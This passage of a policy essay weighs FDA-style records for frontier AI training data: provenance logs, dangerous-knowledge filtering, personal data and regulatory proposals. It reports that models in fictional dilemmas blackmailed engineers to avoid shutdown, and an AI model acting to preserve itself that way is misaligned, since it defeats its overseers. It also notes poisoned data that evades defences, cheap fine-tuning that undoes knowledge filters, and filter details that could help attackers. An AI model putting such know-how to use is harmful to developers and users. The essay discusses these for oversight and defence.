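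Version logs would help most after someone discovers an attack. A developer could use logs like the X-ray firm's to find every model trained on a poisoned source, when it might otherwise have to treat all its recent models as suspect.

Purchasing records suit the later stages of training, where developers buy examples from a limited number of contractors. But knowing the supplier does not make the data safe. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples looked harmless and survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and the trained model.

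Graf and colleagues warn that if developers publish these records, attackers could use the details of the filters to write text that gets through them, although nobody has measured how much this would help. Filter settings therefore belong in a confidential file. Checking provenance at this scale is still an unsolved problem, according to the survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026).

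### Dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by removing the text that contains them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be misused. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, knew much less about the removed topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

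The computing needed to overcome this resistance costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences, about $80 of computing restored the performance on viral proteins that filtering had removed. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker also needs good text to train on, and that the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The attack also requires access to the model's parameters, which developers of closed models do not release.

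Other results vary with the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual tokens about medicine, their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computation. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

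Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. The FDA's questions about cleaning and testing would fill this gap. A developer would record:

- the filter's rules and thresholds, and how many documents each removed;
- the share of known dangerous documents that the filter misses;
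- test results for models trained with and without the filter.

Few developers would train a frontier model twice to get the last item. They could train a pair of small models instead, but this would probably understate the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues.

A list of sources would help little here, because a dangerous passage may come from a respectable journal. Even a perfect account of the filter could not rule out misuse. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use information filtered out of their training data when it appeared in the prompt, and a search tool could put it there.

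Firms that build medical products have a separate reason to want the filtering record. A filter aimed at biological weapons may also remove ordinary text about infectious disease, and the X-ray firm would want to know whether it had before using the model to write about pneumonia. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns more generally that aggressive filters can remove specialised technical content and minority dialects.

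### Personal and illegal material

The same survey describes how models can memorise private records and rare strings of text. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it used "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" and tools to help keep out sexual content involving minors. A reader cannot tell from this how much of either remained in the training data.

Records of consent and permitted use would help with data that a developer buys or collects from its own users. For example, they could show that patients had agreed to let their medical records be used only for research. Crawled pages mostly lack such permissions, so the developer would instead document how it searched them for personal data and test the search software with planted examples, as in the search for copied test questions.

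Illegal images need different treatment, because an outside auditor usually cannot legally open or copy them. The developer can log how many files matched the lists of known images that child-protection organisations maintain. The log would show that the check took place, but the check would miss images not yet on the lists.

None of these records can show whether the finished model will repeat someone's address. The survey suggests testing for this by planting made-up strings in the training data, much as in the membership tests. The result would belong in the file beside the filtering record.

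### Hazards from later training and from use

Some of the most worrying behaviour of frontier models has no obvious source document. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from a list of the domains crawled for training data.

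O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove. Filtering seems to work poorly against tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, because these do not depend on precise facts. They cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the results so far.

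Developers also shape such tendencies in later training, through the tasks they set and the answers they reward. A device-style file could record these tasks, the grading rules and the graders' known errors, much as the FDA asks about a reference standard. The file would probably be more useful for explaining bad behaviour afterwards than for predicting it.

Other hazards depend on what people do with a model. A user may trust it with a drug dose, or an attacker may retrain a downloaded copy. Medical devices have usage problems too. Ren and colleagues found reports of them for 31 devices, 12 of which the makers had recalled. If a narrow product with written instructions can have such problems, data records will offer little protection against them for a model without a single intended use.

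### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Proposals to borrow from the FDA usually go well beyond records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers of foundation models should have to show a regulator that their models are safe before release, with further checks throughout a model's life. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which a firm would need a regulator's approval, based on safety experiments, to market a frontier model or, in some cases, even to develop one.

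The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies produce evidence because they cannot sell a drug without it, while large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. The gaps in device makers' public summaries support this argument.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI*, are more cautious. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends on the results, and they warn that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly. The problems they identify include the difficulty of defining the regulated product, deep uncertainty about possible harms, and the chance that risks will spread from one place to another. Version records would help with the first problem, because a regulator could at least say which model it had examined, but they would not help with harms that nobody has thought to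 test for.

The argument became more practical in 2026, when the White House began evaluating frontier models before release. In July, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the process might amount to an FDA for AI, with obscure standards and no way to know what would make a model safe enough. Later that month, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the voluntary framework was close to final, but that it was still unclear how the reviews would work or which models they would cover.

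Cato's complaint is strong, and it also supports written requirements. A device maker may find the FDA's list long, but can read it before it starts collecting data.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes an alternative modelled on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates brokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a government agency could, but it would depend on the firms it inspected. An FDA-style system still has prominent supporters. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported in October that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called for one.

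Developers can be required to keep records before this dispute is settled. The EU already requires technical documentation without requiring approval, and a self-regulatory body could demand the same records as a licensing agency.

### Cost, small firms and regulators' capacity

Computing is a small part of the cost of such records. O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 550 billion tokens in a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, that comes to about $11,500. Filtering 25 trillion tokens the same way would cost about $520,000. At the same price, training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost roughly $100 million if the chips ran at about a third of their top speed.

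Staff, lawyers and storage would add fixed costs, which would burden small firms most. But a team from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute documented its filtering in more detail than any frontier developer, and small open developers have published the best training-content summaries. Waiting for approval is a greater danger to a small firm, because it has to pay salaries while earning nothing from the product. A rule could limit the burden on small firms by requiring short records from all developers and the expensive tests only from developers of frontier models.

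Regulators' capacity is harder to expand. The FDA pays for part of its device reviews with fees from applicants, and an AI regulator could do the same. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the AI regulator would receive far fewer files than the FDA does. It would still need people who could find weaknesses in a description of a data filter, and frontier developers compete to hire them. The EU postponed its rules for medical AI partly because the bodies that would assess the products were not ready. If nobody qualified reads the files, they will mainly help investigators after an accident.

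The objection that such records would become a box-ticking exercise has the best evidence behind it, including the lack of detail in device summaries and OpenAI's reused wording. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking only for entries that might change a decision. For example, it could ask for filter test results instead of a statement like "We filter our data rigorously", because finding that the filter missed 30 of 100 planted documents could delay a release.

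Lee and colleagues propose a stronger remedy for devices, in which clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. A regulator with the power to license frontier models could use the same approach. A developer that had promised to measure how much its filter missed would then lose permission to sell the model if it did not report the result.
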